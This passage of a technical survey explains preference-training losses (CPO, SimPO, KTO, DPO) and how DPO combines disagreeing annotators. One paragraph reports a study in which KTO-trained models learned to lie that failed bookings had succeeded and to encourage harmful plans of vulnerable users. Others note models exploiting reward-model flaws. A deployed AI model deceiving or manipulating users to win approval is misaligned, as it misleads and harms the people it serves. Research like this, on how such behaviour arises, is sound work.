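Xu and colleagues tested CPO on ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model that had stopped improving with SFT. They used about 2,000 sentences for each of five languages, translated to and from English. Each sentence had three translations, by a human translator, GPT-4 and ALMA. Two automatic metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored them without reference to the human version. The researchers used the highest-scoring translation as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one, and discarded the third. Adding a small set of human-labelled pairs brought the total to 22,000 pairs. Training updated 12 million added parameters, about 0.1% of the model's size.

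The table gives average KIWI-XXL scores.

| Model | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA before preference training | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| SFT on preferred translations | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| DPO | 82.1 | 81.4 |
| DPO with the imitation term | 84.7 | 82.4 |
| CPO | 85.7 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4 | 83.8 | 82.6 |

Adding the imitation term to DPO achieved nearly three quarters of CPO's advantage over DPO when translating from English, and almost all of it when translating into English. Removing the reference model mainly saved computation. The SFT row shows that imitation alone was not enough, so the rejected translations also contributed. But they had to be realistic. When the researchers replaced them with copies of the preferred translation that had random words missing or swapped, the score for translation from English was only 83.1.

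The metric that produced these scores had also helped choose the preferred translations, so the model could have learned to score well on it without translating better. Several checks make this less likely. Training on pairs chosen by only one of the two metrics also raised scores on the other, and a metric from a different family, BLEURT, rose by about one point. Four bilingual speakers rated 400 translations from Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 to 5.16. They rated the CPO model's translation higher in 37.5% of cases, the original model's in 22.2%, and the two equally in the rest. BLEU, an older metric that counts words shared with a human translation, fell from 31.9 to 27.0 for translation from English, but Xu and colleagues consider it outdated for strong models.

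Human preferences had almost no part in the training. Annotators compared translations by Google Translate and GPT-4 for about 2,000 sentences, in only two translation directions. They called nearly a quarter of the comparisons ties, which the researchers removed, and split the rest almost evenly between the two systems. Adding these pairs made no clear difference to performance. Xu and colleagues suggest that the ties and possible human bias may explain this, since annotators sometimes preferred a Google translation where the researchers preferred GPT-4's. CPO cannot distinguish errors from real differences in taste in such cases.

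### SimPO's average and margin

Without a reference model, a loss based on total log-probability favours short answers, since each token adds a negative number. To rank a long preferred answer above a short rejected one, training has to raise the probabilities of long sequences artificially. SimPO avoids this by averaging over tokens. It also requires the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin, γ:

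L_SimPO = −(average over preference pairs of log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π_θ(y_l|x) − γ ))

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. Suppose the preferred answer has 40 tokens with a total log-probability of −40, and the rejected one has 20 tokens with a total of −24. The totals favour the rejected answer by 16. The averages are −1.0 and −1.2, which favour the preferred answer. With β = 2 and γ = 1, values that Meng and colleagues used for one of their models, the calculation is

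2 × (−1.0) − 2 × (−1.2) − 1 = −0.6, and −log σ(−0.6) = 1.04

Without the margin, the loss would be only 0.51. To meet the margin, the averages have to differ by γ/β = 0.5, so if the preferred answer's average stayed the same, the rejected answer's would have to fall to −1.5. Unlike ODPO's offsets, this margin is the same for every pair.

Meng and colleagues argue that the average log-probability matches what guides generation, and so removes DPO's mismatch, but the match is only approximate. In the example, the whole rejected answer is e¹⁶ (about 9 million) times as likely as the preferred one, so a model that samples one token at a time would produce it that much more often. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* notes that nobody has a clear way to sample from length-averaged probabilities.

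Averaging nevertheless helped a lot in practice. On AlpacaEval 2, a SimPO model built on Mistral 7B reached a length-corrected win rate of 21.5%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. Without averaging, SimPO scored 11.9% and produced long, repetitive text. With averaging but no margin, it scored 16.8%. Raising the margin kept improving the model's ranking of unseen pairs, but beyond some point it reduced the win rate. It also lowered the average log-probability of preferred answers, so SimPO does not prevent likelihood displacement.

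### Does SimPO need an anchor?

SimPO's loss does not penalise distance from the starting model. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence stayed reasonably small anyway. They attribute this to a low learning rate, a varied dataset and the robustness of language models, but add that the model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) gives a derivation of SimPO like DPO's. It replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more answers. The best policy is then proportional to exp(r/α), where α is the weight of the bonus. The remaining steps follow DPO and give a loss without a reference model. The entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution, which is also the reference in CPO. SimPO's averaging and margin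 are practical additions that the derivation does not produce.

The same objective worked badly when models generated fresh answers during training. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. All three exploited flaws in the reward model at a learning rate where training with a KL penalty worked well. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its SFT version even at a twentieth of that rate. The smallest model did improve with a lower learning rate, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus. These were single runs, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. Çağatan and Akgün suspect that SimPO works offline because the fixed dataset and the margin partly substitute for the reference model. If so, developers who move to online training would lose some of that protection.

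SimPO can also fail offline. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) trained three newer models on UltraFeedback and found that SimPO sometimes made them worse than SFT alone. Gemma3-4B's Arena-Hard score fell from 7.6 to 0.7 with SimPO but rose to 11.8 with DPO. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 32.1 to 25.8 with SimPO and rose to 39.0 with DPO. Afanasyev and Iov were promoting a rival method and used the same SimPO settings for every model, although Meng and colleagues stress that SimPO needs careful tuning. The results therefore show that SimPO is fragile when untuned, not that it is generally worse than DPO. The rival method includes an imitation term, and removing it hurt Gemma3-4B more than removing any other part of the loss.

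### The 2024 comparison and later tests

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with eight other methods on four models. The table shows results for the main variants on Llama-3-8B, trained with SFT and then on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.2 | 3.3 | 46.3 |
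| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 38.7 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 17.8 | 22.7 |
| CPO | 10.8 | 5.8 | 46.9 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 12.5 | 39.0 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 23.4 | 31.5 |

SimPO had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score on all four models. CPO beat it once on Arena-Hard, but its answers were on average 50% longer, and Arena-Hard does not correct for length.

The mathematics column nearly reverses the order. CPO gained least in chat, but on all four models its GSM8K score was above the SFT model's or less than two points below it. SimPO lost 15 points on Llama-3-8B and 18 on the version Meta trained to follow instructions. Displacement is one possible reason, since a right and a wrong answer in mathematics can differ by a single token, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". Meng and colleagues suggest adding an imitation term to SimPO for such tasks.

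SimPO's lead in chat largely disappeared in a later comparison. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested DPO, IPO, SimPO and five other methods under a common procedure. It tried at least six values of β and four learning rates per method, on models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families, and repeated the comparison on mathematics with Qwen 2.5. After tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse, which suggests that much of SimPO's reported advantage came from the settings. Results depended most on whether a loss compares the two answers in a pair, as DPO, IPO and SimPO do, or pushes each up or down separately. The comparison did not include CPO or KTO, so it does not test their places in the 2024 table.

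### What a win rate leaves out

Neither comparison shows whether a model respects differences between people or situations. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one it wrote. It also judges the answers to Arena-Hard's 500 questions. A judge that favours plain explanations will reward a model for giving them to everyone, including clinicians. AI models usually chose the winning answers in the training data too, so a high score may mean only that one AI model's preferences resemble another's.

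Human votes solve only part of this problem. A SimPO version of Gemma-2-9B rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena. This shows that the gains were not limited to AI judges, but the ranking pools the votes. If half the voters are patients and half are clinicians, a model that wins 50% of comparisons with each group has the same overall win rate as one that wins 90% with patients and 10% with clinicians. Telling the two models apart requires recording which group each voter belongs to and calculating a separate win rate for each group. A single win rate also does not show whether a model won because it was more accurate or more fluent.

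CPO and SimPO need less compute than DPO and change how training handles length and how stable it is, but they learn from the same three fields. When annotators are evenly split between the technical and the plain answer, DPO and IPO keep the reference model's balance between the two. SimPO has no reference model, and its loss is lowest when both answers have the same average log-probability. CPO's preference term favours equal total probabilities, while its imitation term raises the probability of both answers. The mix of technical and plain answers may change, but clinicians and patients still get the same mix.

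## Learning from single labelled answers: KTO

CPO and SimPO simplify DPO's loss but still need two answers to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) needs only one answer, labelled desirable or undesirable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that most feedback in practice has this form, because users press thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. A patient can reject the technical answer to the blood-test question even if nobody has written the plain one.

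### What KTO takes from prospect theory

KTO takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) illustrates the theory with a gamble that has an 80% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. The gamble pays $60 on average, but most people would give it up for far less.

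The theory measures each outcome z from a reference point z₀, such as the money a person has now:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for gains, and −λ · (z₀ − z)^α for losses

For most people, α is below 1, so each extra dollar matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity). λ is above 1, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases (loss aversion). With α = 0.5 and λ = 2, chosen for easy arithmetic, a $100 gain has a value of 10, a $400 gain only 20, and a $100 loss −20.

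KTO keeps prospect theory's reference point and diminishing sensitivity, makes loss aversion optional, and replaces the power curve with the logistic function σ. It drops probability weighting, which describes how people give extreme outcomes too much weight, for example by treating a 20% chance of the top prize as if it were 30%. Liu and colleagues, two of whom helped develop KTO, acknowledge that a theory based on choices about money may not apply to text.

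### The loss and its reference point

In KTO, the outcome is the answer's log-ratio, the same quantity that DPO uses. Its distance from the reference point is

z = log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − z₀

and the loss is the average, over all labelled answers, of

λ_D · (1 − σ(βz)) if the answer is desirable

λ_U · (1 − σ(−βz)) if the answer is undesirable

Training makes desirable answers more likely and undesirable ones less likely. Apart from β and the λ weights, each answer's gradient is scaled by σ(βz) · σ(−βz), which is greatest at the reference point and shrinks in both directions. The table compares this factor with DPO's weight on a pair whose log-ratios differ by z, at β = 0.1.

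| z, or difference in log-ratios | KTO's weight | DPO's weight |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| −20 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DPO and KTO both make only small updates on examples that the model already gets right. On examples that it gets badly wrong, DPO makes its largest updates, while KTO makes almost none.

The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Estimating it properly would require sampling new answers, which is slow, so KTO uses the answers already in the batch. It pairs each prompt with the answer to the next prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If four mismatched log-ratios are 3, −1, 2 and 0, the reference point is 1 for every answer in the batch. The correctly matched answers would be a poor sample because people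 often selected them for being unusually good or bad.

The reference point, z₀, therefore roughly measures how far training has moved the policy, and includes no information about a person's circumstances or expectations. A clinician, a patient and someone who wants a poem all get the same z₀ if their prompts are in the same batch.

KTO's developers intend z₀ to discourage the policy from raising a good answer's log-ratio by moving far from the reference model in general, since z₀ then rises too and the loss hardly falls. But training treats z₀ as a constant when it computes the gradient, so z₀ can change the size of an answer's contribution to the update but not its direction. *Explicit Preference Optimization* criticises this shortcut because training then doesn't strictly minimise the stated loss, which could in principle prevent convergence.

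The KTO paper also defines a wider family of human-aware losses, which apply a non-decreasing value function to the difference between an answer's implicit reward and a reference point. DPO and the clipped version of PPO both belong to this family. In DPO, the reference point is the rejected answer's implicit reward and the value function is log σ. The paper attributes part of these methods' advantage over plain imitation to this shared form. However, "human-aware" describes only the loss's mathematical form, since a loss can qualify without anyone checking its value function against human judgments of text.

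### Unequal weights for good and bad answers

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable answers count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains KTO by loss aversion, with a thumbs down producing a stronger gradient than a thumbs up, but both weights are 1 by default. KTO's developers recommend making the total weight of the desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. With one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. After correcting for the unequal numbers, desirable answers count slightly more than undesirable ones, the reverse of loss aversion. For tasks such as avoiding toxic text, the developers suggest giving undesirable answers more weight instead.

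The weights also determine how much approval an answer needs for training to favour it. Suppose many annotators label the same answer and a share q of them find it desirable. Their labels push it up with strength q · λ_D, and the others push it down with strength (1 − q) · λ_U. The net push is upwards if q exceeds λ_U / (λ_D + λ_U), which is one half with equal weights and two thirds if λ_U is twice λ_D. KTO can therefore apply an absolute standard, which DPO's pairs can convey only indirectly. An answer with a misspelling and one that recommends ten times the right dose of a drug still count equally if both get a thumbs down, unless the developer has ratings and gives extreme ones more weight.

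### The original experiments

In 2024, KTO's developers compared it with DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They split preference pairs into single answers, labelling each preferred answer desirable and each rejected one undesirable. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with the datasets' target answers for SFT. After SFT, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, though the difference was statistically significant only at 7 and 30 billion. On the Pythia models, there was no significant difference.

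KTO might still have benefited from training on both answers to each prompt. To rule this out, the developers removed up to 90% of the desirable answers from Llama-7B's training data and raised λ_D to compensate. The model still beat its DPO counterpart. They also trained Mistral-7B on only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. It won 63% of comparisons, against 65% for KTO with all the answers and 60% for DPO. The Mistral results show that KTO can work without pairs, but the margin of almost 4 points on each figure is too large to show that it beats DPO with less data.

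The largest gain came from training a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO with z₀ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with a DPO-style curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |

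KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on GSM8K. The variant in the last row replaces KTO's curve with one that still makes large updates on badly misjudged examples, and it scores 11 points lower than KTO. This is the best evidence that ignoring such examples can help. But every GSM8K score is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 problems. On a sample that small, the 4 points lost by holding z₀ fixed could be chance. KTO also did worse than DPO on a multilingual question-answering test, scoring 31.2 against 36.5.

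### What later comparisons found

Meng and colleagues did not find the same large gain in mathematics, as KTO and DPO had almost the same GSM8K score on Llama-3-8B. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, also found little difference between the two when they trained programming models on answers from the same pool. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) tested several DPO variants, including KTO, on writing Amazon reviews in the style of particular users, and none consistently beat DPO.

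*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found a similar pattern across 20 DPO variants. It used each one to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times, and none did significantly better than DPO. Five runs may be too few to detect a gain of a point or two, but the results suggest that very large gains from changing the loss are unusual.

KTO stood out on safety in one study. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Olmo 3 7B without SFT on prompts about cybercrime and tested it on prompts about violence. A moderation system classified 76% of the model's answers as safe with KTO, compared with 58% with DPO. But KTO generalised poorly in a summarisation test, where the win rate of a Llama model trained on Reddit posts fell by 38 points on news articles, compared with 4 points with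 GRPO.

KTO, like DPO, works better with fresh answers from the model being trained. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, online versions of DPO, KTO and GRPO had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of the offline versions. The *Humanline* method closed this gap with fixed data by repeatedly replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and limiting how much each token's probability ratio can count. The limit is a stand-in for probability weighting. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, which could help for reasons unrelated to human perception, so the experiment supports the method more strongly than the psychology behind it.

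### When labels contradict each other

KTO's developers also prove a theorem about people who disagree. Suppose there are only two possible answers, 60% of annotators prefer A to B, and the reference model gives A a probability of 20% and B 80%. DPO's best policy then has

odds of A against B = (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β) × (0.2 / 0.8)

At β = 1, the odds of A are 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, so A has a probability of 27% and the policy is still more likely to give the answer that most people reject. With equal weights, every KTO update moves probability towards A, whichever answer the reference model is more likely to give.

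The theorem matters less at the settings developers use. At β = 0.1, the same odds are 57.7 × 0.25 = 14.4, so A's probability is about 94%. DPO's optimum favours B only when β is above 0.29. For it to favour B at β = 0.1, the reference model would have to make B at least 58 times as likely as A. This can easily happen with two particular long texts, but is less likely with two broad styles of answer. A developer who sets a high β is also asking the model to stay close to the reference model.

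The theorem also implies that KTO favours the majority when people disagree. At DPO's optimum, each pair from the 60% has a weight of 0.4 and each pair from the 40% has a weight of 0.6, so the two groups have equal and opposite effects on the model. KTO gives no extra weight to the labels that the model is violating. With equal λ weights, a thumbs up and a thumbs down on the same answer always have equal and opposite effects, so the larger group determines the direction of every round of training. If training continued indefinitely in this two-answer case, A's probability would approach 100%, even if only 51% of annotators preferred it.

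### Are the ignored examples errors?

KTO's developers argue that ignoring hard examples can help because real feedback is noisy, and an answer labelled desirable but with a very low log-ratio may be mislabelled. This is plausible where labels can be wrong. *SeaPO* (2025) adds deliberate errors to rejected answers. It found that on the original data, where both answers in a pair may be correct, KTO improved modestly while DPO's results fluctuated.

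An unusual label may instead be correct for a different person. Suppose nine in ten annotators picture a patient and one pictures a clinician, and the dataset doesn't record which. KTO makes the technical answer less likely. Once that answer is 40 below the reference point, each clinician's label has about a fourteenth of its original effect, so a later batch of labels from clinicians would correct the model slowly. Under DPO, the clinicians' pairs would gain weight as the model came to favour the other answer.

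The loss cannot distinguish an accidental label from a clinician's judgment. Discarding hard examples therefore helps when they are errors, but loses information when they record a minority preference or a different situation. KTO's developers warn that the method may miss data that are hard to learn but necessary, and suggest a lower β and longer training. They also note that favouring the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

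### Cheaper feedback without direct comparison

Single labels are cheap enough to collect from many more people, including groups that paid annotation tends to miss. They can also avoid some contradictions between annotators. If clinicians approve of the technical answer and patients approve of the plain one, KTO can raise the probability of both, whereas a preference pair must mark one as worse. This advantage disappears when developers make the labels by splitting pairs, because they then label an answer "undesirable" when the annotator only judged it worse than the alternative.

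But a thumbs up shows only that the user was pleased. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model learned to lie that a booking had succeeded, because users could not see that it had failed. In another, only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving normally with everyone else. Williams and colleagues blame the feedback, not KTO, and saw similar results with another training method. The experiment also shows that single labels can teach a model, for better or worse, to adapt to its user when the prompt contains the necessary clues.

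KTO loses the information that comes from comparing two answers. Two answers with a thumbs up may differ greatly in quality, and a strict user may reject an answer that a lenient one would accept. When the same person compares two answers, their general strictness cancels out. Comparing two similar answers can also isolate one criterion, although DPO doesn't always learn well from such pairs. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) describes DPO failing on tool calls where the right and wrong versions often differed in a single parameter value.

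Labelling each part of an answer can restore some of this detail. Nechnech and colleagues divided programs into functions, tested each one separately, and added the results to KTO's loss, so that one faulty function no longer made the whole program count as bad. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 11.5% higher than with ordinary KTO on BigCodeBench Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, but this was a gain of less than one percentage point because the model could solve few of the tasks. When the labels came from a language model's judgment instead of from running the code, the language model reported too many failures and the trained model got worse.

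## What DPO learns when people disagree

When people disagree, KTO follows the majority of labels on each answer. DPO's behavior is less obvious because it has to fit a single set of scores to comparisons from people who may want opposite things.

### One set of scores for two groups

Suppose every clinician scores the technical answer to the blood-test question 2 points above the plain one, and every patient scores it 2 points below. Under the Bradley-Terry model, clinicians choose the technical answer 88% of the time and patients 12%. If half of the annotators are clinicians and half are patients, the technical answer wins 50% of comparisons, and DPO learns a score gap of 0, the same gap it would learn if nobody cared about style.

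If 70% of the annotators are clinicians, the technical answer wins 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 65% of comparisons. DPO learns the log-odds of this win rate, a gap of 0.63. But the average of the annotators' own gaps is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. The two numbers differ because the logistic function that converts gaps to probabilities is curved, so averaging the probabilities gives a different result from averaging the gaps.

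A single annotator can produce the same result as two groups of people. If the annotator pictures a clinician in 70% of comparisons and a patient in the rest, and nobody records which, DPO still learns a gap of 0.63.

A policy trained on these labels gives the technical answer far more than 65% of the time. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer half the time, a gap of 0.63 multiplies the odds of the technical answer by e^6.3, or about 540. The policy then gives that answer 99.8% of the time, so patients almost never get the plain one.

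With only two answers, some score gap always reproduces the win rate. With three, there may be no set of scores that reproduces every win rate. Suppose a mixed answer falls halfway between the other two, so clinicians score the technical, mixed and plain answers 2, 1 and 0, and patients score them 0, 1 and 2. With 70% clinicians, the technical answer beats the mixed one 59% of the time, and the mixed one beats the plain one equally often. Each of these win rates corresponds to a gap of 0.374. Gaps add up in a Bradley-Terry model, so the technical answer should lead the plain one by 0.75 and beat it 68% of the time. It actually beats it 65% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.63.

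*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley-Terry models need not be a Bradley-Terry model. The example shows that this can happen without circular preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the log-odds around triangles of answers to define a measure that is zero exactly when some set of scores fits the preferences. In the example, the mismatch around the triangle is 0.75 − 0.63 = 0.12.

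### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses all such cases together as hidden context. This includes the annotator's identity, the situation, instructions that differ between parts of a dataset, and random lapses of judgment.

When no scores fit the data exactly, the trained scores are a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on unlimited, evenly sampled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating an alternative. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's implicit reward also ranks answers this way, but with alternatives weighted by how often they appear in the dataset.

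This happens because DPO's loss is at its minimum only when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Otherwise, a small change to some answer's score would lower the loss. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so answers with higher actual win rates end up with higher scores. IPO uses this ranking explicitly, but in DPO it is a by-product. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of voting rules in machine learning, describes loss functions as implicit rules for combining preferences, which developers often adopt without examining them.

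Borda count depends on where an answer falls in each person's ranking, and much less on how good or bad they think it is. If people always choose the answer they score higher, an answer's Borda count is the average of its percentile ranks across people. If one person finds an answer slightly dull and another finds it dangerous, both may rank it last, and the two rankings then count the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that Borda count ranks answers in the same order as the average score if people's deviations from that average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each. Random slips of judgment may meet these conditions, but the deviations among clinicians and patients are not independent, because anyone who scores the technical answer unusually high also scores the plain one unusually low.

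### Where Borda count and average reward differ

Shirali and colleagues construct four examples in which the two rules favour different answers. Groups are of equal size unless the table gives percentages.

| Example | Scores in each group | Highest average reward | Highest Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outvoted minority | 90% of people: A 0.5, B 1; 10%: A 0.5, B −10 | A | B |
| Mediocre compromise | Short, medium and long summaries: 0, 1, 4; 4, 1, 0; 0, 1, 0 | Short and long | Medium |
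| Irrelevant alternative | A, B and C: 6, 1, 2; 3, 9, 2 | B | A, but B if C is absent |
| Sampling | A, B and C: 6, 1, 4; 3, 9, 4 | B | B if C is 2% of the answers, A if it is 4% |

In the first example, answer B slightly pleases most people and offends the rest, but DPO favours it because it wins 56% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case, a college admissions assistant trained on feedback from mostly well-off students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. The well-off students benefit slightly, while low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

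The compromise example is less worrying than the ranking suggests, because the medium summary's average win rate is only 50.2%, against 49.9% for each of the others. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces all three lengths equally often, DPO would produce medium summaries 36% of the time and short and long ones 32% each. Maximising average reward under the same KL penalty would produce short and long summaries 49% of the time each. DPO's main failure here is learning almost nothing from strong preferences that cancel out.

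In the third example, B narrowly beats A when they are the only two answers. Adding C, which is nobody's favourite, puts A ahead because A beats C 86% of the time and B beats C only 63%. In the last example, a small change in how often C appears has the same effect. As with IPO, the ranking depends on the mix of answers, so more data with the same mix would not help.

Shirali and colleagues used 19 surveys by the US pollster Pew Research Center to see how often this might happen with real opinions. They split respondents by political leaning and estimated a score for every option from how often each group chose it. For 306 of 1,519 questions (20%), changing how often each option appears as an alternative could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top option. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking.

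In one survey question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice, while "not at all likely" had the highest average reward. But the two rules agreed on most questions, often because the groups had given similar answers. In many of the questions, people described themselves or predicted their own behaviour, which is different from choosing between two answers from an assistant. The surveys show that the problem can arise with realistic opinions, but not how often it affects preference datasets.

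### Reversals when everyone agrees

The mix of pairs can also distort what DPO learns when everyone has the same preferences. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can represent every probability distribution, and *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) traces the problem to policies that cannot.

Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can make A more likely only by making B less likely. The policy starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely.

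Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. DPO raises θ until A leads C by the right amount. At β = 1, this gives A a probability of 67%, B 9% and C 24%. B, the best answer, is now the least likely, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If nearly all the comparisons had been between A and B, training would have correctly favoured B.

RLHF avoids this reversal if its reward model learns the three rewards correctly. The policy then maximises its average reward minus the penalty, and how often each pair appeared no longer matters. Gopalan and colleagues' repair, AuxDPO, aims for the same result without a reward model. It adds a trainable correction to each answer's implicit reward in the loss, and restricts these corrections to ones that would not change RLHF's best policy. In the example, the rewards split into two parts:

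(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1)

The policy can represent the first part, which favours B. The corrections account for the second part, which assigns A and B equal values and so gives no reason to favour either. This argument holds for small changes to the policy, and therefore for a high β.

In practice, AuxDPO trains two extra numbers per preference pair and uses a penalty to enforce the restriction. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, compared with 27% after DPO and 25% before training. These scores do not show that preventing reversals caused the gain. A language model is also far more flexible than the one-parameter policy in the example, so the example is weak evidence of how common reversals are.

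AuxDPO assumes a single true reward for everyone, so it would not distinguish clinicians from patients even if it removed every problem caused by a limited policy.

### Why anonymous choices hide the average

Changing the loss cannot replace Borda count with average reward, because anonymous comparisons do not contain enough information to calculate the average. In the 70/30 example, the technical answer wins 65% of comparisons and leads by 0.8 points on average. It would also win 65% if 80% of annotators preferred it by 1.49 points and the other 20% preferred the plain answer by 10 points, but its average lead would then be −0.81. No algorithm can use the win rate to distinguish these two populations, although a different answer has the higher average reward in each.

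Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average scores from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any model in which choice probabilities change continuously with the score gap. *The Sign Estimator* describes how treating everyone as having the same preferences can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

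### What more information buys

Recording which labels came from the same person is a modest change to a dataset. Shirali and colleagues use two comparisons per annotator to estimate how much score gaps vary between people. DPO implicitly treats the population's average choice probability as if it were the choice probability at the average gap. Their corrected loss adds a term for the variance:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V

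Here m is the average gap, V is the variance of the gaps across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In a simulation with three groups, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average reward.

The correction is an approximation and can overshoot. In the 70/30 example, m is 0.8 and V is 3.36. Without the extra term, the formula predicts that the technical answer wins 69% of comparisons. With it, the prediction drops to 55%, which is further from the true 65%.

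The average preference can be recovered exactly if a representative of every group labels every pair. Suppose a clinician prefers the technical answer by 3 points and a patient prefers the plain one by 1 point, so the technical answer leads by 1 point on average. Both choose the technical answer with probability 0.95 × 0.27 = 26%, and both choose the plain one with probability 0.05 × 0.73 = 3.5%. The ratio of these probabilities is e², and its logarithm, 2, is the sum of the two gaps (3 − 1). Dividing by the number of groups gives the correct average, whereas DPO on the anonymous labels would learn a gap of 0.45. Shirali and colleagues use this in a version of DPO that trains only on unanimous pairs and multiplies the implicit reward gap by the number of groups.

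The method's drawback is that it discards every pair on which anyone disagrees. With ten groups, half preferring one answer by 2 points and half preferring the other by 2 points, only about one pair in 39,000 would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any consistent loss in a broad class of direct losses must ignore the pairs with disagreement. A loss is consistent if it finds the best policy given enough data. Developers who want to use all the data must either accept an approximation or give up direct training, for example by training a reward model for each group, relabelling the pairs with the average of the models' scores, and then running DPO.

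A test on Llama-3-8B used three simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised the model's agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers redrew the labels for each pair until all three groups agreed, so neither method lost any pairs. The test therefore didn't measure the main drawback of requiring unanimous labels, which is the loss of pairs.

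### Three answers instead of two

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proposes asking each annotator to choose the best of three answers, and proves that two are not enough. If half the population has one set of preferences and the other half has exactly the opposite, choices between any two answers split 50/50, as they would if nobody had any preference.

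Asking people to choose among three answers can help distinguish opposed groups from general indifference. Suppose clinicians score the technical, mixed and plain answers 1, 0 and −1, and patients score them −1, 0 and 1. If the groups are equal in size, about 38% of people choose the technical answer, 38% the plain one and 24% the mixed one. If everyone were indifferent, each answer would get 33%. The mixed answer's low share is evidence of two opposed groups, even when each person chooses only once and nobody records who they are.

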